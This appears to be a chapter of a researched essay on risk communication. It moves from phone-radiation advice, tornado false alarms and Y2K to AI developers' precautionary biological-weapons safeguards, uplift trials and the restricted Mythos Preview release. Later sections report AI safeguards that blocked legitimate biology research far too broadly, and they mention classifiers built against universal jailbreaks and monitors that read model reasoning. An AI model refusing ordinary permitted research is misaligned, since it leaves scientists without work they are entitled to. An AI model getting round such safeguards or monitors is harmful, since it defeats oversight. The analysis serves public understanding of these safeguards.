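Another explanation is that the message seems to contradict itself. In British focus groups that Boehmert and colleagues cite, one participant said "it's quite contradictory" to report no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. Another said, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". People who notice a contradiction may resolve it by rejecting the claim that the limits are safe.

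The experiments count against this second explanation. The Australians who learned why the authorities gave the advice were no less concerned than those who did not. In both 5G studies, people rated the text with advice as more consistent than the text without it. Perhaps they found it odder to read that uncertainties remained when the text didn't suggest what to do.

The cue explanation fits better, but nobody has tested it directly. An experimenter would need to give people different reasons for a precaution, check that they believe them, and see whether their concern changes accordingly. Some people also draw the opposite conclusion. In a 2004 survey about a British government leaflet on phones, which Böhmert describes, 40% to 50% of respondents said for each precaution that it made them more concerned, while 20% to 30% said it made them less concerned.

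### Is the inference a mistake?

A person who knows little about radiation learns something relevant when a public authority recommends keeping phones away from the head, because authorities are probably more likely to give such advice about a real danger than about an imaginary one. Communication researchers, however, usually treat the concern this advice adds as an unwanted side effect.

How far a person's belief should move depends on how much more likely authorities are to give the advice if phones are dangerous than if they are harmless. If phones are harmless, 20 of the 35 authorities in Böhmert's count, or 57%, gave the advice anyway. If all 35 would give it were phones dangerous, someone who initially saw a 5% chance of danger and learned that their own authority gives the advice should move to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.57), or about 8%. A small increase in concern is therefore reasonable,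 and the experiments found a small increase, although they measured concern on a seven-point scale that cannot be converted into probabilities.

The inference goes wrong if the authority acted for some other reason. An official who recommends headsets to calm a worried public is responding to the worry, not to new evidence about radiation. If people then take the advice as evidence of danger, they mistake a response to their fear for official confirmation of it. Authorities can reduce this risk by giving their real reason, though the Australian result suggests that a short paragraph will not be enough.

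People would also be wrong to conclude from the advice that the harm is likely. Advice that costs €20 to follow makes sense even if the probability of harm is 1 in 50,000, so readers can infer almost nothing about whether its author thinks the probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. None of these experiments tested whether giving the authority's own estimate would help.

### From phones to AI

Böhmert leaves open whether his findings apply to other risks. The inference probably does, since it requires only an audience that cannot assess the hazard but can see somebody acting on it. Most people who hear that a company has withheld an AI model are in this position, and the headlines about GPT-2 fit the pattern.

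The effect may be quite different in size when a company withholds a model. Most people have used a phone for years without noticing any harm, which limits how much one more paragraph about radiation can change their opinion. They have no such experience with an unreleased model. Withholding a product also usually costs a company more than recommending a headset, so people have better grounds for inferring that the company sees a serious risk. Because withholding gives people nothing to do themselves, it resembles the official measures in the Innsbruck experiment more than the personal advice in the 5G studies.

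The results on trust are harder to apply to AI companies, because the agency in the 5G studies sold no phones and had nothing obvious to gain from alarm. An AI company that warns about its own model may gain publicity, and people who suspect this could trust the company less even as they worry more about AI. Researchers could test this by showing people the same announcement of a delayed model, with or without reasons, and attributing it either to the developer or to an independent body.

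## Storm warnings and Y2K: what false alarms and admitted uncertainty do to trust

Participants in the phone experiments read one piece of advice and never learned whether it was right, whereas Americans in tornado-prone areas get warnings year after year and usually learn within the hour whether each one was right. About three in four of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms destroy trust, the damage should be visible among these residents.

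### False alarms and tornado deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After accounting for other influences, such as each tornado's strength and how early the warning came, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

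The study counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter, so it does not show why tornadoes were deadlier in these areas. The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter after many false alarms, but something else about the areas may be the cause.

Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, participants guessed that 39% of the warnings in their area were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. People in counties with more false alarms did not guess higher, and they were no less likely to say they had acted on a past warning, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies.

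This result is fairly precise. The published figures make it unlikely that a rise of one standard deviation in a county's ratio cuts the odds of acting by more than about 8%. However, the ratio is a crude measure of what people had experienced. The average county received only about 13 warnings in the five years Lim and colleagues counted, so chance alone could easily move its ratio by ten percentage points.

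They also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. This may not mean that false alarms keep people alert, because people who rated the warnings as more accurate were also more likely to report acting, and the two ratings were almost unrelated. Perhaps some participants gave high answers to every question. Those who had taken shelter also had more reason to remember that no tornado came.

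Other surveys point the other way. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of 804 people in which those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less willing to act on a future warning. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms damaged trust.

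### Why laboratory results are clearer

In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, each cancellation made the next threat less believable.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave people a task closer to real forecasting. Over a series of simulated nights, participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. A computer program advised them, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. Among the 354 participants, those who got more false alarms followed the advice less, though the effect was moderate (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015).

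A small cut in false alarms made no significant difference. Lim and colleagues cite this result as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, although the same experiment found one. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Roulston and Smith had recommended publishing probabilities a decade earlier, on theoretical grounds.

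Missed events damage trust differently from false alarms. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues, described in Nautilus, participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Those whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not they had a warning, because they no longer believed a forecast of safety.

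People in laboratory experiments see the outcome of every alarm within minutes and usually have nothing else to go on. A family in Alabama may get two or three warnings a year, and can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask the neighbours. When a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the Weather Service can record a false alarm, but residents may call it a close call. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official false alarm ratio therefore misstates how many warnings were false.

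When alarms are unmistakably false, people respond more as they do in laboratory experiments. Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam with a warning siren. In July 2020 a crew set the siren off by accident, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads, and some expected to die. The siren gave seven more false alarms over the next four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and nobody else came. Yet the director of the town's senior centre told Nautilus that the false alarms had left her organisation better prepared.

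The evidence suggests that false alarms make people respond less, but usually not as abruptly as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell slightly, but the share of tornadoes they warned of fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons and Sutter had calculated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

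### Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility?

If probabilities help people use a warning, the person giving it has to admit that it may be wrong. Many experts fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit this.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one of them, some participants read that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Others read the same figure with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the experiments, participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. One of the experiments used a real article on the BBC News website.

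The result also held during the pandemic, when people had more reason to care about the numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran an international experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty damaged trust more. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded in its *Paper Summary* that giving the public numerical uncertainty "is fine".

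These were mostly statistics about the present or recent past. Forecasts of harm raise a further problem, because often nobody can put limits on what might happen. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise from global warming. Some read only the most likely figure, while others also read the worst case, or both the best and worst cases.

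Adding both the best and worst cases to the most likely figure increased trust in the scientists, but adding the worst case alone did not. According to Stanford News (2019), reading both cases raised the share of people with high trust by 7.9 percentage points. Among people who read both cases and then a statement that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, that share was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the most likely figure.

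Disagreement among experts seems to be the most damaging kind of uncertainty. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice sorted earlier experiments by the kind of uncertainty they used. Ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none, while reports that scientists disagreed tended to have negative effects. Results for gaps in knowledge were mixed.

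People warning about a speculative hazard often cannot give a range of outcomes, the kind of uncertainty that audiences accept most easily. The mirror-life warning could not honestly have included a best and a worst case with the confidence of a sea-level forecast, and scientists' estimates in the bird flu dispute differed by a factor of 40 million. OpenAI's admission in 2019 that it was "not sure" came without numbers. An invented range might win more trust at first, but it would be misleading.

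Most of these experiments also measure trust only on the day people hear the claim, before events can prove a confident speaker wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave people a confident or an uncertain announcement about Covid vaccines, followed by information that conflicted with it. Support for vaccination and for the government fell further among those who had read the confident version. Admitting uncertainty may therefore reduce trust a little at first but preserve more of it later, though one online experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

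### How often do early warnings prove wrong?

A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, but a warning about a chemical or a new technology can stay unresolved for decades. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count how often regulators had acted against dangers that turned out not to exist. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, checked each against later scientific reviews, and accepted only four as false alarms.

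Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later published the full list:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
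| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu vaccination |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators ignored. Only four of the 88 cases, less than 5%, were false alarms, but this percentage depends heavily on the definitions. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was at least 67% confidence that the activity had not posed the suspected risk. Proving that something is harmless is hard, so many cases stayed unsettled. Among the 32 cases classed as either real or false, 12.5% were false. That share would rise to 56% if the unsettled cases all proved harmless and fall to 6% if they all proved dangerous.

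It makes sense for a study of regulation to count only cases where a regulator acted, but this rule excludes some of the clearest false alarms. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet a warning of one led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. The case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Finding that a risk was real also doesn't show that the response was proportionate.

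Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that some of the "real" risks were not real. He argued that the review had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

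Better definitions would not fix another weakness of the list, which is that most of its cases come from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. One would expect a list of alleged false alarms to contain an unusually large share of real false alarms, which helps Hansen and Tickner's argument. But critics write about famous disputes, so the list may leave out alarms that died down quickly. The cases of ignored dangers come from a separate collection, whose editors chose them because regulators had ignored the dangers. The two lists therefore cannot be used to work out how often early warnings in general prove wrong.

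### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country, and he asked Congress for $135 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. On those figures, a vaccine that prevented the whole loss was worth buying if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 3.5%, even without counting the lives it would save.

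The pandemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million vaccinations, because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then it knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. It later paid $83 million to people who said the vaccine had harmed them.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but they are more critical of how the government reached it. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never seriously discussed this at its meeting. A few members rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They may have been right, but the public never saw the argument. A British study had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed minor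 symptoms.

### Y2K

The review covered health and the environment, so it left out Y2K, probably the best-known alleged false alarm of its time. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65.

Anyone could demonstrate this fault, known as Y2K, by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. But people could only speculate about whether thousands of such failures at once would bring down power grids, banks and telephone networks, because testing that would have meant setting the whole world's clocks forward.

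The research firm IDC estimated that the world spent $308 billion preparing for Y2K, including $134 billion in the United States. On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on and the banks opened as usual. There were some failures. The American military lost data from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and a computer in Sheffield gave 154 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

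Y2K is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that unrepaired systems would have caused a disaster or only a nuisance. A country that repaired its systems thoroughly would probably have had a quiet New Year either way. If the chance of a quiet New Year was 95% under the disaster theory and 99% under the nuisance theory, then observing one lowers the probability of the disaster theory only from 50% to 49%.

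Countries that did little to prepare are more informative. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared far less than the English-speaking countries and had hardly more trouble. Many small businesses and American schools had also done little. Suppose a poorly prepared country had a 20% chance of a quiet New Year if the disaster theory was true, and a 95% chance if it was false. A quiet New Year there would then lower the probability of the disaster theory from 50% to 17%.

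Defenders of the preparations dispute the 20%. Italian banks ran software from the same international suppliers as American ones, so they received many of the same repairs. Countries that started late could copy solutions that others had already paid for, and some depended less on computers. If these advantages gave a poorly prepared country a 60% chance of escaping harm even if the danger was real, the probability that it was real falls only to 39%. All these numbers are invented, but much of the real dispute is about how far some countries benefited from other countries' work, which no one measured at the time.

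The people who know most about the Y2K repairs are hard to treat as neutral, because their profession was paid to find the faults. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem for a large consultancy, saw faults that outsiders did not, and he still maintains that the danger was real and that hard work averted it.

The $308 billion spent on Y2K went to very different systems, some more worth repairing in advance than others. If repairing a bank's ledgers cost $10 million and losing them would have cost $1 billion, the repair was worth making if the chance of losing them without it was above 1%. If checking a school's attendance program cost $10,000 and fixing it after a failure cost $5,000, the school should have waited even if failure was certain. The quiet New Year in poorly prepared countries is good evidence that many organisations spent too much on systems like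 the school's, but much weaker evidence against repairing systems like the bank's.

### What risk communicators advise

Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, American consultants who have advised health agencies on how to talk about risk, think officials are usually too reassuring. Officials fear panic, which Sandman and Lanard consider rare. They advise officials to describe the worst case openly and say how unlikely it is. If officials must err, they should err on the alarming side, because the public forgives an unnecessary warning more easily than a false reassurance.

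Part of this advice has support. The Covid vaccine experiment suggests that overconfidence damages trust when contrary news arrives, and Hembach-Stunden's participants stopped believing forecasts of safety after several misses. But neither study shows that people forgive false alarms more easily than misses, and Ripberger and colleagues found that both reduced trust. Howe's results also suggest that adding a worst case does little to increase trust unless a best case accompanies it, although Sandman and Lanard recommend stating worst cases mainly so that people can prepare.

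The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, gives more technical advice. Its 2019 guidance on communicating uncertainty recommends ranges and probabilities over vague words, and attaches numbers to the words its scientists do use, so that "likely", for example, means a probability of 66% to 90%. Experiments support the use of ranges, and the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in some two dozen countries that people understood words like "likely" better with the numbers printed beside them. There is less evidence on what to do when scientists cannot defend any number.

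Advice about what to do after a false alarm has the least evidence behind it. In 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, ordered coastal evacuations before a storm. Waves of up to about 10 metres did little damage, and critics called the evacuation an overreaction. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) recommend that authorities publish a review after every such event that explains what they knew and why they acted. They also want communities to help decide in advance what should trigger a warning. California already requires public reviews, but Eaves and colleagues say such reviews tend to focus on what the agency learned rather than on public legitimacy. They cite no test of whether people who read a review are more likely to evacuate the next time.

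## Biological-weapons safeguards adopted because the danger could not be ruled out

Eaves and colleagues wanted New Zealand's communities to decide before the next storm what should trigger a warning. AI developers have similarly tried to set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards against biological weapons without knowing whether a model had reached the threshold that required them.

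A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. "Significantly" and "meaningfully" are vague, so each company has to decide which test results would meet its threshold.

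Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, such as a virology exam, so a model that does badly is probably harmless. A rule-in test can show that a model is dangerous, but it usually requires a trial in which people attempt a realistic task with the model's help. A model can pass the exams long before anyone has run such a trial, and until then the developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

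That interval can be long. An essay from METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, describes a laboratory trial that took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. Safeguards also take months to build, so the essay advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. Anthropic likewise said it wanted to practise using its safeguards before it had to rely on them.

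### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections but "could not rule out the need" for them. Anthropic called the decision proactive, but its policy already required these protections for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It therefore had little choice once the tests were inconclusive.

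The system card, a report on a model's tests that developers publish alongside it, gave these results for Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Test | Reassuring result | Worrying result | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score as a multiple of the score without AI | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
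| Second long virology task | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | fewer than 27 of 33 | 27 or more | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet and averaged 25%. Another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed and averaged 63%, but everyone in the trial made critical errors.

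The multiple of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the limit to be reassuring. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the published margins of ±13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6. The trial could hardly have confirmed the danger either. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have produced a multiple of only 4.

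Sonnet 4 scored between the reassuring and worrying levels on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic judged it safe enough for the ordinary protections. Anthropic therefore didn't decide on test scores alone. It also relied on expert opinion, including reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried.

Opus 4's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's replies to block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's restrictions. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

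Because no classifier is perfect, the safeguards blocked some users' requests by mistake, and Anthropic had to pay for additional computing. It expected the mistakes to affect little traffic and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It kept some test results secret and did not describe the attacks it was most worried about, in case doing so encouraged somebody. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, on the general fear that Claude might help "a novice terrorist" make a much more destructive weapon.

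### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and use a person's email and files. The company wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the product as High anyway and called this a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

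Anthropic said it could not show its model was safe, whereas OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that its product was dangerous. OpenAI's statement is even less informative, because a company could say this whether it had strong evidence or almost none. A review on the blog AI Lab Watch, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the product did about as well on OpenAI's tests as o3, an earlier model. If so, the new rating may reflect greater caution at OpenAI as much as any increase in ability.

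OpenAI trained the product to refuse dangerous requests and added always-on classifiers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and expert review of suspicious requests. According to Fortune, the product would refuse requests that "could potentially" help someone make a biological weapon. Such a broad rule is bound to block some honest researchers too.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High rating a significant step. The AI Lab Watch reviewer was less impressed, particularly with OpenAI's standard for protecting models from theft. The reviewer considered it weak or vague and thought outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met it.

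### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Once their tests no longer showed that their models were too weak to help an attacker, both companies acted as if the models could help.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any danger, whether its probability is 50% or 0.01%, and neither company said what probability it had in mind. A developer can also lose the ability to rule out a danger either because the model has become more capable or because the test was too easy all along.

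Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would significantly help novices, and that any such model would do well on the rule-out test. If half of all harmless models also do well, a good score raises the probability of danger to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 18%. If every harmless model does well, the probability stays at 10%. By May 2025, a good score on one of Anthropic's virology exams no longer helped distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged to be safely below the threshold, scored higher than the average expert.

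A precaution can be worthwhile even if the test provided no new information. Suppose there is a 10% chance the model could help an attacker and, if it could, a 2% chance each year that someone would use it in a successful attack. The yearly probability of an attack is then 0.2%. If the attack would do $50 billion of damage and the safeguards would prevent it, they are worthwhile under the cost-loss rule at any price below $100 million a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the estimates of probability and damage that "cannot rule out" omits. A narrow classifier may easily satisfy the rule, while one that blocks most biology questions may not.

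Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it did not say what result would lead it to that conclusion. The exams could no longer provide such a result, so the evidence would probably have to come from trials with people.

### Do AI models help novices?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running such a trial. An earlier OpenAI study tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students and found no statistically significant benefit. Both companies tested written plans, and a person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

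*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work by 153 people with little laboratory experience. In summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

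Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as the fivefold increase that Anthropic would have found alarming.

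The trial also showed signs of a smaller benefit. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and generally got further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence. Their estimate for the core tasks was 1.3, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%. Whether an increase of that size matters depends on how many people would try.

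This trial comes close to the evidence that might have let Anthropic lift the protections on Opus 4. Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8, slightly above the top of the trial's range. However, the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and many made poor use of the models (40% never uploaded a picture). Users with more practice might have benefited more. The companies had also released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

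The benefit was far larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes tests on 57 novices, most with some scientific and programming background. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Laboratory work needs manual skills that are hard to convey in text, which may explain much of the difference. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

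METR's essay reports that the laboratory result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also warns against relying on one trial alone, since real attackers might get more help from the models than the participants did.

### Is the risk inflated?

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how the company had reached its conclusion and whether such evaluations measure an amateur's chance of making a weapon. The laboratory trial made this question more pressing, because good exam scores had clearly not led to completed laboratory work.

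A cruder objection, which OpenAI's Boaz Barak acknowledged some people hold in remarks collected in *GPT Agent is standing by*, is that models only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. The trials test this directly, because their control groups could search the internet. Anthropic's trial and the computer-based tests are evidence against the objection, but the laboratory trial does not settle whether it holds for practical work.

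Others accept the danger but think companies are testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. If that is right, a threshold based on what novices can do could be reached too late to serve as a warning, and a trial in which AI gave novices little help would be weak evidence of safety. Trials of experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to score.

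### How the precaution passes to later models

OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-5, as High in August 2025, and its paper *GPT-5* repeats the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word. In 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, announcing that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in an upcoming model.

Anthropic has similarly extended its precaution from one model to the next. Its current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is close to its 2025 threshold. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It applied the protections because Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as passing the threshold.

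This reasoning can exempt only weaker models from the safeguards, as it did Sonnet 4. Exempting a stronger model would require new evidence that the earlier models were harmless, and Anthropic has less reason to look for that evidence once the safeguards are running. According to the same card, the company may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. This saves effort, but it also makes a provisional precaution likely to become permanent.

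Anthropic's wording has become firmer in places. In the card's summary, it judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", though it holds its judgment on chemical and biological risks "with some uncertainty". The evidence had grown stronger, since the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks. In 2025, any score above 0.80 counted as evidence that a model was dangerous. Anthropic now calls such scores "notable" and concludes in the body of the card only that the model may have crossed the threshold.

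The burden on users has also grown. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. One reviewer, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August 2026 update cut these redirections by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

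Anthropic replied that it had known the blocking would frustrate legitimate users, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good argument for launching with a crude classifier and improving it quickly, but a weaker one for continuing to block professional research. Anthropic is developing an access programme for vetted scientists who do such research.

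Other critics think the companies can too easily loosen their own rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written when Opus 4 came out, accused the company of retreating from its promises and pointed out that such policies are voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of a later system card. Anthropic says its methods have to change because the risks change as models improve. Overall assessments suit ambiguous evidence better than a single cut-off, but they make it harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

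Anthropic still rules out that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably falls short of it, but objected that the decision rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk.

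## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. No policy required this decision, whereas Anthropic's own policy had left it little choice about the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The danger this time was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. An attacker needs to do both: find a mistake in a program's code, then use it to make the program do something it should not, such as hand over private files.

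Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

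Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Coordinated disclosure gives developers time to fix a single flaw before it is made public, and the project applied the same logic to a whole ability.

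Anthropic said in the model's system card that its scaling policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require the restriction. Outsiders therefore had no threshold for judging when the restriction should end. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but did not say how well they would have to work.

### What outsiders could check

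When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, the misuse it feared was hypothetical, whereas Anthropic could point to real flaws that software makers had since repaired. Anthropic published technical details of some of these flaws, along with a system card of more than 240 pages. Its risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covered the danger that the model itself might misbehave, not that hackers might use it. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, criticized the system card's chapter on hacking for not giving the number of flaws the model had found; the figure of "thousands" came from the announcements.

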